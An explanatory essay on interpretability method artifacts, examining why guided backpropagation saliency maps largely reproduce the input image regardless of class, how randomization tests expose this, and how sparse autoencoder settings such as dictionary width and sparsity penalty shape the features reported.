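# Method artifacts mistaken for model structure, from guided backpropagation to feature splitting

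## When a method supplies the structure it reports

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. An interpretability method takes a network and some inputs and returns something a person can read, such as a heatmap over a photograph or a list of concepts that a language model seems to represent. The result depends on both the network and the method's rules and settings. A method artifact is a pattern in the result that comes from those rules or settings rather than from the network.

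Guided backpropagation, a 2014 method for drawing heatmaps on images, produces crisp pictures in which the animal in a photograph stands out from its background. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared these pictures with the output of an edge detector and found them strikingly similar. The edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image without using a neural network, so a crisp heatmap may not show which pixels mattered to the network.

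Sparse autoencoders, a newer method, break a network's internal state into a dictionary of separate "features", and the researcher decides how large the dictionary will be. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of networks that outline structures in medical images, trained dictionaries of three sizes on the same network. The smallest gave broad features, while the largest gave narrow fragments and many dead features that contributed nothing. The study settled on the middle size as the best compromise.

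### From a network to a heatmap

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum before passing the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. The usual nonlinear function in image networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An image classifier starts from pixel values and ends with one score per class, such as "tabby cat".

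The gradient of a class score gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel alone changed slightly. Software computes it by backpropagation, working from the score back to the image one layer at a time and multiplying by the weights. At a ReLU, the gradient passes through unchanged if the input was positive and becomes zero if the input was negative, because a small change in a negative input would have left the output at zero.

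A toy score for a two-pixel image is S = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂). For the image (2, 1), both ReLUs are on and the gradient is (3, −4). For the image (1, 2), the first ReLU is off and the gradient is (0, −1). If the weight 3 is changed to 5, the gradient for the first image becomes (5, −6). The gradient depends on the weights as well as the image, as an explanation of a particular network should.

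Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, displayed the gradient as an image. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the sizes of the weights rank the pixels by influence. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. They took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, kept the largest value across the colour channels, and plotted the result as a heatmap. Such a heatmap, meant to show which parts of the input influenced the output, is called a saliency map.

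A gradient saliency map takes a single backward pass to compute and needs no labels beyond those used to train the classifier. "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" also used these maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a large image-recognition contest. It reached 46.4% error against the winner's 29.9%, even though its network was never trained on object positions. This is decent evidence that the maps carry some information about where the object is, though a colour-segmentation step also contributed to the result.

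Plain gradient maps look noisy. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, which makes the maps much cleaner. But Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) observed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the cleaner map stays almost the same whichever class score the backward pass starts from.

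### Activations, features and superposition

Saliency maps are drawn over the input, while sparse autoencoders are applied to the network's internal state, its activations. An activation is the vector of numbers a network holds at a given layer for a given input. A language model has one at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). In some vision networks, some coordinates of the activation vector each stand for one recognisable thing. This seems to be rare in large language models, where one coordinate often responds to several unrelated things.

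The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat a feature as a direction in activation space, and an activation as the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a network can store many more features than it has dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, measuring one feature also picks up a little of the others present. This interference stays low if features are rare, because they seldom occur together.

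Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example small enough to check by hand. A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two on-off features. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are on, because h is then zero. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this failure occurs with probability p², or once in ten thousand inputs for p = 0.01.

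In these toy models, the experimenters supplied the features. Nobody has a list of features for a trained language model, and researchers do not fully agree on what would belong on one. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property a human can understand, but leaned towards defining it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. Under any of these definitions, a feature is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it.

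### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train on a large collection of activations in the hope of recovering the features. Its encoder turns an activation x, a vector of n numbers, into a vector z of m numbers, where m is usually much larger than n:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions d₁ to d_m, plus a constant vector c:

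x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the following quantity small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant λ times the L1 norm of z, which here is the sum of z's entries because the ReLU leaves none of them negative. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the error term stops the encoder from producing sparse labels that don't reflect the activation, and the penalty stops it from using many small values on every input. The decoder directions normally have length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making z tiny and the directions long.

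Each of the m entries of z is a latent. A row of W and an entry of b determine when it fires and how strongly, and it adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction. Before training, the researcher chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary width, and the penalty weight λ. A larger λ lowers L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries of z, which lets the researcher set L0 directly.

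Shi and colleagues keep the word "latent" for these entries because it is an open question whether any given latent matches one of the model's features. The distinction matters at the dictionary sizes in use. One dictionary for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were live. Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, and its creators warned that counting 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features, since many latents probably overlap.

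The loss also introduces an error that can be calculated. Suppose an activation consists of one feature with strength a, and the SAE has a latent whose direction matches that feature exactly. If the latent takes the value z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero when a is below λ/2. Even with the right direction, the SAE therefore understates strengths above λ/2 by that amount and misses weaker occurrences. Nothing in the network corresponds to this shortfall, and doubling λ doubles it. It is a clear method artifact, but a fairly harmless one, because the formula gives its size.

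Artifacts in the choice of directions are harder to spot. The same pressure towards few active latents can favor splitting one general latent into several narrow ones when the dictionary is wide. It can also leave a general latent inactive where a more specific latent has taken over its contribution, or assign one latent to a combination such as "red square". A method's inductive bias is the set of preferences that determine which of several possible answers it returns.

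### Changing the model and changing the settings

An inductive bias affects the result only when more than one answer is possible, which seems to be the usual case in interpretability. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces many of the field's false findings to non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well, and incidental choices of data, training procedure and settings determine which one a researcher finds.

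One way to separate method from model is to hold the method fixed and change the model. The position paper takes its title from an experiment of this kind in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis. They found spots in the fish that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, although a dead fish could not have responded to them.

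A randomization test checks whether a method's output depends on what a neural network learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed rerunning the method on a network of the same architecture that either has random weights or has memorised randomly shuffled training labels. If the output depends on what the original network learned, it should change substantially. A heatmap that stays the same cannot help anyone debug the network. Researchers can turn the comparison into a statistical test by repeating it over many random networks and counting how many score as well as the trained one. With twenty random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the customary 0.05.

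A result that persists when the trained model is replaced with a random one may still reflect something real about the data or the architecture. *Dead Salmons* fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights, and trained a simple classifier on its activations. Although the network had learned nothing about sentiment, the classifier predicted whether a review was positive with better than trivial accuracy. It probably found a real pattern in the data, since words themselves carry sentiment and random layers scramble words without erasing them. As for the architecture, Adebayo and colleagues point out that untrained image networks already produce useful representations, and that a randomly initialised network fitted to a single image can remove noise from it. A saliency map that ignores the weights might therefore contain real information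 about the architecture, though they would trust it only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

A change in output when the network's weights are randomized does not validate a method. *Dead Salmons* describes beating a random network as a low bar. Even a heatmap of pure noise, generated using the network's weights as the random seed, would pass this test, because different weights would produce different noise.

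The other approach is to hold the model fixed and change the method's settings, such as the width, λ or the random seed. The three dictionaries in *Med-SegLens* amount to a test of this kind. Since the network is the same each time, any difference between the outputs has to come from the method. It doesn't follow that the outputs are unreal. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks as the dictionary grows, and treats this as a loss because the network may use the general category. But a network could represent both the category and its members. A small dictionary would then use its few latents for the general property, and a larger one would have room for the details, just as a county map shows roads that a national map leaves out.

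Agreement across a method's settings is weaker evidence than it seems that a structure belongs to the model. The understated strengths calculated above occur at every width and for every positive λ, so a researcher who varied only the width would never notice them. Guided backpropagation has hardly any settings to vary because its treatment of the ReLU defines the method, so the informative comparison is with a different backward rule.

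Some SAE latents are dense, firing on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes more than 50%, which is odd for a method designed for sparsity. Several groups saw them, but it was unclear whether they were artifacts until *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorted them into types. Some types correspond to things other researchers had already found in language models, such as directions that encode position in the text. I think it matters that this evidence came from outside the SAEs, because neither rerunning an SAE nor randomizing its target could have supplied it.

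Intervention is another outside source of evidence. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature, from the presence of a property in the activations up to an account that correctly predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. Claims near the top require a researcher to alter the direction inside the network and measure the effect on the output. The network may still have been using a direction whose removal changes nothing, because networks often have redundant pathways, and one may compensate when another is removed.

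## How guided backpropagation redraws the input image

Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at the ReLUs. Nie and colleagues studied how this change produces clean-looking maps that hardly depend on the class.

### Three rules for passing back through a ReLU

Let y be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass. On the backward pass the ReLU receives R, the gradient of the class score with respect to its output, and passes down a number T that stands in for the gradient with respect to its input. Write I(t) for a switch that equals 1 when t is positive and 0 otherwise. In the notation of Nie and colleagues, three methods compute T as follows:

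Plain gradient: T = I(y) · R

DeconvNet: T = I(R) · R

Guided backpropagation: T = I(y) · I(R) · R

The plain gradient is blocked only at units that were off in the forward pass. DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014 to trace a unit's activity back to the image, blocks negative gradients instead, whether or not the unit was on. Guided backpropagation applies both blocks. A unit with input y = 2 and incoming gradient R = −3 passes down −3 under the plain gradient and nothing under the other two rules. With y = −2 and R = 3, only DeconvNet passes anything down.

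A negative R means that a more active unit would lower the class score. Discarding it gives a result that is no longer a gradient, although it looks like a way of keeping only the evidence for the class. The toy score from earlier, S = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂), has the gradient (3, −4) at the image (2, 1). Guided backpropagation returns (3, −3) because it drops the ReLU with the negative weight. At the image (1, 2) it returns (0, 0), although raising the second pixel would lower the score. *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) compared eight ways of running a network in reverse, including these three, and noted that only the plain gradient has an immediate interpretation.

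People adopted guided backpropagation anyway, mostly because it produced better pictures. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016), a study of networks that answer questions about photographs, cites the method's sharper images and its advantage over DeconvNet in the higher layers of a network. The part of the study's models that processed the question had no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation produced true gradients for the words but altered ones for the pixels. Comparing the importance of a word with that of an image region therefore meant comparing two different quantities.

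Guided backpropagation also worked on networks without max-pooling layers, where DeconvNet struggled. These layers, common in image networks, keep only the largest response in each small window, and DeconvNet relies on a record of that response's position. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to look inside networks without max-pooling, and presented their variant as suited to a broader range of network structures.

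### A patch worked by hand

A convolutional network applies each of its filters, which are small sets of weights, to every small patch of the image. Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), a bright pixel beside a dark one. The network has four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each appears twice, once with a top weight of +1 and once with a top weight of −1, where the top weight is the filter's weight in the class score. A filter's response is its dot product with the patch, and the filter is active if the response is positive.

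| Filter | Response to (1, 0) | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, active | (1, 1) − (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | 1, active | (1, −1) − (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | −1, inactive | nothing | (−1, 1) | nothing |
| (−1, −1) | −1, inactive | nothing | (−1, −1) | nothing |
| Sum | | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

Under the plain gradient, the two copies of each active filter cancel. DeconvNet keeps all four filters with a positive top weight, and these also cancel because their directions balance. Guided backpropagation keeps only filters that are active and have a positive top weight. Their sum is (2, 0), twice the patch. Software rescales a map before displaying it, which removes the factor of two, so the displayed map looks the same as the patch.

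Another class uses the same filters with the sign of every top weight flipped, so its score is exactly the negative of the previous class's score. Guided backpropagation now passes through the other copy of each active filter and returns (2, 0) again, so two classes with opposite scores receive the same map.

The cancellation is exact only because the weights are tidy. Suppose the two copies of (1, 1) have top weights 2 and −1, and the two copies of (1, −1) have 1 and −3. The plain gradient is then (−1, 3), which looks nothing like the patch. Reversing the top weights turns it into (1, −3). Guided backpropagation gives (3, 1) before the reversal and (4, −2) after it. Both point mostly along (1, 0). With hundreds of filters, the deviations from that direction would average out.

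If the network has only the filters (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the map of a flat patch such as (1, 1) is blank, because both filters respond with zero. The patch (1, 0) activates the filter (1, −1), so its map is (1, −1), a bright pixel beside a dark one, which forms an edge. The patch (5, 4) gives the same map, because these filters respond only to differences. The first layer of a trained image network consists largely of filters of this kind, which is why guided maps of trained networks look like line drawings.

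An evenly lit region can therefore vanish from the map even when it decides the class. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, built such a case from generated grey images that each contained one circle of uniform brightness. The circle's brightness determined the class, but they deliberately used separate ranges, so that one class might cover 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240. Their larger network reached 98.2% accuracy against a baseline of 35.3%, and 97.6% on a version with scrambled pixels, which left no shapes to use. Because guided backpropagation tends to stress edges whether or not they matter, Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy modified the method to measure the effect of small patch patterns instead of single pixels. On many test images, the modified maps highlighted the inside of the circle.

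### Why random weights return the photograph

Nie and colleagues proved a general version of the patch example for a network with random weights. The network takes an image x, applies N filters w₁ to w_N to each patch y_j, passes the responses through ReLUs, and adds them up with top weights V to get a score for each class k:

f_k(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ V_ijk · ReLU(wᵢ · y_j)

All weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c, so the network has learned nothing. The paper's Theorem 1 states that, if N is large enough, the guided backpropagation map for any class k is still approximately the input image x.

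The proof handles one patch at a time. For each patch, the map is a sum of N terms, one per filter. Each term is max(V, 0) times the filter if the filter is active, and zero otherwise. For large N, the sum divided by N is close to its average over the random weights. The top weight V and the filter are independent, so this average is the product of two simpler averages, one over V and one over the filter.

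The average of max(V, 0) is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. The plain gradient has V instead, which averages zero. Blocking negative gradients matters because it makes this average positive.

The other average follows from splitting each filter into a part along the patch and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part doesn't affect whether the filter is active and is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so it averages to zero. The part along the patch counts only when it is positive, and its average is again c/√(2π). The average active filter, with inactive ones counted as zero, is therefore c/√(2π) times the patch scaled to length one, y_j/‖y_j‖. DeconvNet omits the forward block, so it averages over all filters and gets zero. Theorem 2 accordingly states that the plain gradient and DeconvNet both return approximately Gaussian noise in this network.

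Extending the result from patches to the whole image requires two more assumptions, which appear only in the appendix. Guided backpropagation rescales every patch to length one, so adding the overlapping patches multiplies each pixel of the photograph by the sum of 1/‖y_j‖ over the patches that cover it. To get x from this, Nie and colleagues assume that all the original patches have the same length, and they ignore the border, where fewer patches cover each pixel.

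Real photographs do not satisfy the assumption of equal lengths. In the worked example, the patch (5, 0) produces the same output, (2, 0), as the patch (1, 0). Likewise, a dim corner of a photograph should appear in the map about as strongly as a sunlit wall. The argument therefore recovers the photograph with its local brightness evened out, which is a looser recovery than "approximately x" suggests. The conclusion that the map does not depend on the class still holds, because the distortion depends only on the image.

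In their acknowledgements, Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt, who later published his own analysis of such methods, for pointing out an error in the proof of Theorem 1. They do not say what the error was. The appendix mistakenly places inactive filters on the plane perpendicular to the patch, although the rule sets them to zero. Both versions average to zero, so this does not alter Theorem 1.

### Small filters, many filters and pooling

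The average emerges only if there are enough filters for the size of the patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that an error of ε requires roughly p/ε² filters, where p is the number of weights in each filter. A 3×3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters at most. In a fully connected layer, each unit has a weight for every colour value of every pixel, or 150,528 weights for a standard 224×224 colour image, and the same error would require about 15 million units. The clean maps therefore depend on the local connections of a convolutional network as well as on the backward ReLU.

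They checked this on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random three-layer convolutional network with 256 filters of size 7×7, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the other two methods produced noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three produced noise. They then shrank the photograph to 64×64 for the fully connected network and raised its hidden layer to 70,000 units. The picture was still worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

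The formula does not quite predict that last result. The shrunken image has 12,288 values, and 70,000 units for 12,288 weights is a better ratio than 64 filters for 147 weights. Overlap is probably part of the reason. The filters are seven pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so they cover most pixels about twelve times, and the errors of overlapping patches partly cancel.

With max-pooling, DeconvNet behaves much like guided backpropagation. During the backward pass, a pooling layer sends the signal only to the position that had the largest value in its window on the forward pass, and that value was usually positive. Pooling therefore blocks most of the signal that DeconvNet, unlike guided backpropagation, would otherwise pass through units with negative responses. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to the random network, DeconvNet's map changed from noise to a recognizable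 cat, while the other two maps hardly changed.

The substitute is imperfect because exactly one position wins in each window, even when every response is zero or several are positive. Adding more filters does not remove these errors, and Nie and colleagues suggest that the errors cause the odd texture in DeconvNet pictures.

Mahendran and Vedaldi had already varied the backward ReLU rule and, separately, whether the signal followed the pooling record or went to the centre of each window. The edges of objects appeared only when the backward rule blocked negative values. The pooling record made the images slightly clearer, but the guided rule without it gave arguably crisper images than DeconvNet.

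### What training changes

Trained networks do not satisfy the assumption of random weights. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier with 16 layers of weights, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph when the weights were random, but after training it showed the outline of the animal with much of the background gone. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which moves the filters into a small part of the space of possible filters. Patches that activate none of these filters disappear from the map, as the flat patch did above. This filtering is a real property of the trained network, and a linear edge detector does not reproduce it.

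The class still has little effect, and their explanation for this is less secure than Theorem 1. They plotted the weights of two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer, found nearly identical histograms, and inferred that every unit in this layer sends back nearly the same picture. A class score combines those pictures using non-negative weights, so the result would be nearly the same picture for every class. However, two units can have identical histograms while their large weights are attached to different inputs, so the case for trained networks rests more on the experiments.

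One experiment tested which layers matter by loading trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and leaving the later ones random. As the number of trained convolutional layers grew, more of the background vanished from the map. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, using random weights in the fully connected layers made almost no difference, although such a network cannot classify anything. A second experiment randomized one layer at a time in an otherwise trained network. Randomizing the first layer blurred the map. Randomizing a layer in the third block left the map clean but kept much of the background, while randomizing one in the fifth block left it clean with the background gone. The early layers evidently shape the map more than the late ones.

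These results count against the paper's strongest claim, that the maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. The maps do depend on the convolutional layers, which determine what information can reach the decision. But they don't show how the final layers use that information to choose between classes, which is what someone would need to know to explain why the network chose "tabby" over "tiger cat".

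To test whether the maps depend on the class, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet images, drew maps for two randomly chosen classes, and measured the average distance between them. The distance was far larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both the random and the trained VGG-16. The large distance does not show that the plain gradient is informative, since its maps of the random network are noise, and two noise images are also far apart. But the small distance for guided backpropagation is a clear failure for a method meant to explain a particular class.

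In the other test, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot. The guided and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, as copies of the photograph would, since the photograph had hardly changed.

The same pattern appeared in ResNet-50, a deeper network whose skip connections carry signals past some of its layers. Its maps also had a grid-like texture, which Nie and colleagues tentatively attribute to the skip connections.

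### The plain gradient may have a similar problem

Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi to support the claim that plain gradient maps depend strongly on the class, but the 2016 experiments they cite seem to conflict with it. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran an image through AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, and stored which ReLUs were on and which positions the pooling layers selected. They then started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all units. With the plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation alike, the three starting points produced nearly the same picture, especially for deep layers. They concluded that the stored forward information largely determines the output, whichever unit the researcher selects.

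The two findings may be compatible. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared pictures by eye, and a plain gradient map is a fuzzy patch that can stay in the same place while its pixel values change completely. The distance that Nie and colleagues measured would reflect those changes. If this is right, the plain gradient carries information about the class that a person looking at the heatmap may not be able to see.

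Even the extent of the highlighted area can mislead. For a unit in a middle layer, the picture covers only the part of the image that the unit can receive input from, which depends on the architecture. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw the same extent in a network with random weights. A highlight around an object may therefore be compact because of the choice of layer.

The maps were still useful for finding objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi combined them with GrabCut, a standard program for cutting out the foreground of an image, and came close to the best published results on an ImageNet segmentation task. The maps picked out whatever recognisable object was in the foreground, whichever class was selected.

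### Products of non-negative matrices

Guided backpropagation is one of a family of methods that replace the gradient with another backward rule. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved a result about a different group of these methods, which use the z⁺-rule. This rule starts with a relevance score for the class. Each unit then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, they receive three quarters, one quarter and nothing. For each layer, the shares form a matrix with no negative entries, and the final map is the product of these matrices applied to the starting vector.

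Products of non-negative matrices tend to lose information about the starting vector. For example, applying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) three times takes (1, 0) to (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). It takes (0, 1) to (13, 14), so two perpendicular vectors end up pointing in nearly the same direction. Sixt and colleagues proved that if the non-negative matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no pair of orthogonal columns, their product converges to a rank-1 matrix, which sends every vector to a multiple of one fixed vector. The last layers, which decide the class, can then change only the overall scale or sign of the map, and normalization removes the scale.

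The theorem covers the methods that use the z⁺-rule, which are Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop, and the version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that counts only positive contributions. It does not cover guided backpropagation, DeconvNet or the related method RectGrad. These multiply by weights of both signs, and their extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, so no fixed chain of matrices describes it. Sixt and colleagues say these methods fail in a different way and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory.

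"When Explanations Lie: Why Many Modified BP Attributions Fail" reports an experiment that started the backward pass from two random vectors and measured the angle between the results, using 200 images and several networks. For most of the altered rules, including guided backpropagation, the two results were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and a form of LRP that is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input.

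Sixt and colleagues also consider why so few people noticed. Nobody has a correct heatmap to compare with, so a strange map is easy to blame on the network. The common image datasets contain a single labelled object per picture, which hides a failure to distinguish classes. For some tasks, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, local detail may be enough. They also contrast the maps, which mostly highlight outlines, with earlier work finding that image networks rely more on texture. For example, a network shown the shape of a cat filled with elephant skin tends to answer "elephant".

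### The alignment account

A more recent theory is meant to cover both branches at once. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) define input alignment as the cosine of the angle between a map and the image. They observe that guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition all delete some terms from the backward pass, and that the deletions always increase the match between the backward signal and the activations of the layer below. In guided backpropagation, each unit adds its activation times its backward signal to the match. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so dropping the negative signals can only raise the total.

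Their first theorem reaches the same conclusion as Nie and colleagues for a network with one hidden layer, but requires only that the random weights favour no direction over any other. Gaussian weights satisfy this condition, and so do weights spread evenly around a ring. The weaker assumption makes sense because the perpendicular parts in the proof above cancel by symmetry, which does not depend on the Gaussian's bell shape. The hand-worked example does not meet the condition, since its four filters point only along the diagonals. The patch (2, 1) activates the same two filters as (1, 0), so guided backpropagation returns (2, 0) for both.

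Zheng and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on VGG-16 with three kinds of random weights. Gaussian and ring-shaped weights recovered the image about equally well, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did much worse and distorted the colours. Zheng and colleagues present this as a failure of Nie and colleagues' older theory, which they read as predicting that Gaussian weights should beat both alternatives. That seems unfair, because the theorem applies only to Gaussian weights.

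A further theorem, on depth, shows that a backward signal that already matches a layer's activations recovers the image at least as well as a random signal does, so a good match in the upper layers carries downward. The theorem assumes that the layer's weight vectors are all orthogonal and equal in length. Zheng and colleagues found that random VGG-16 weights nearly meet these conditions and that trained weights are further from meeting them. The claim to need milder assumptions therefore holds for one hidden layer with random weights. For the trained networks that people want to explain, the theory is a plausible extrapolation.

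One experiment helps show where the picture comes from. Researchers replaced the backward signal at a middle layer with the layer's own activations, then continued the backward pass down to the image. The result matched the photograph more closely than any of the standard methods did, and the procedure never used a target class.

Zheng and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion than Nie and colleagues do. They argue that the maps show which information from the input the network uses, and that the mistake was to read them as importance scores for pixels. To test whether this information is enough for a decision, they fed guided maps back into a small image classifier as input. The classifier was more often right about the original images when its decision held up on the guided map than when it changed a lot. This is some evidence that the maps preserve content the network relies on,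 but it does not show which part of that content favours one class over another.

They also argue that some changes to the upper layers do affect the maps. Replacing the upper weights with random ones left the maps nearly intact, but setting almost all of them to zero removed much of the content. They take this as evidence against the rank-1 explanation, but the two may be compatible. Sixt and colleagues had noted that convergence in convolutional layers is mostly local, so the upper layers can still brighten or dim whole regions of the map. Cutting nearly all connections in an upper layer could plausibly blank out some regions.

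### Class information that normalization hides

In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) reply most directly to the image recovery theory, arguing that guided maps do contain information about the class. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on photographs that often contain several kinds of object, and drew one guided map for each class present. The maps for any two classes in a picture covered almost exactly the same pixels, as the theory predicts. But before rescaling, the average values of the two maps differed by 0 to 80% of the larger average. The usual rescaling for display hides this difference.

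A difference in average values is weak evidence that two maps highlight different pixels. If one map is exactly half the other at every pixel, their averages differ by 50%, but both show the same picture. The recovery theory allows for this, since the class can affect the overall scale that normalization removes. A map shows which pixels favour one class only if it still differs from the other class's map after rescaling.

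Gu and Tresp's proposed fix looks for a difference between the guided maps of two classes. It divides each colour channel of each map by its total, subtracts one class's map from the other's, and keeps the positive part. If guided maps were only scaled copies of the image, this subtraction would leave nothing. Gu and Tresp tested the method on images altered to fool the network, perturbing the pixels that each saliency method ranked highest. Perturbing the pixels chosen by the subtracted maps restored more of the network's accuracy than perturbing those chosen by the other methods. The subtracted maps also changed when an attack succeeded. When the network mistook a photograph of a vulture for a kite, the subtracted map shifted from the head to the wings, while the ordinary guided map showed the same strong details of the picture whether or not the attack had worked.

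So guided backpropagation maps probably contain a small class-dependent signal on top of a large copy of the image. A person looking at a map mostly sees the copy, and recovering the signal requires subtracting a second map computed for a rival class.

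## Randomization tests for saliency maps and what they prove

Nie and colleagues could prove their result only for random networks and relied on experiments for trained ones. Adebayo and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a general test that anyone can run on a heatmap method without knowing how it works internally.

### Scrambling weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomized the top layer, which produces the class scores, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the layer nearest the pixels, comparing the saliency map with the original at each step. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, a pretrained ImageNet classifier. In separate runs, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest trained, to find out which layers each map depends on.

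"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports a test on small networks trained with shuffled labels, using images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing pictures). Each network was trained until its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of its training images. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measures the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which measure how well the maps agree on the order of their pixels by value. One uses the signed values and the other uses the absolute values, which treat evidence for and against a class alike. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two maps by their averages, spreads and covariance. The fourth correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs), which record the direction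 of the edges in each block of a picture. For calibration, the paper compares the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four measures are within 0.002 of zero.

### Which methods passed

The plain gradient passed because its maps changed as the layers became random. Grad-CAM also passed. It takes the coarse map of each filter's responses in the last convolutional layer, weights it by the average gradient of the class score with respect to those responses, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part.

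Guided backpropagation failed the randomization test, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in either method's maps on any network or dataset, however many layers they randomized. In one example, they compared guided backpropagation maps of an X-ray from two networks with the same architecture, one trained to estimate a child's age from the skeleton and the other with random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

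Guided backpropagation failed less completely in the label test. When the network had only memorized random labels, the method's maps of digits changed but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. A person would probably find such a map a sensible explanation.

The four measures did not always agree. For Inception v3, Grad-CAM scored about as high on SSIM as the two failing methods, so it would have failed too if judged by SSIM alone. Its maps are smooth patches, and two smooth maps can easily have a high SSIM score even when they highlight different places.

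### Edges without training

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most and also changed least under randomization. In another check, they blacked out everything in an image except its edges, and the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as for the full image. The edges often belong to the object that the class names, so a viewer who sees an outlined bird and the answer "bird" may think the outline shows why the model gave that answer.

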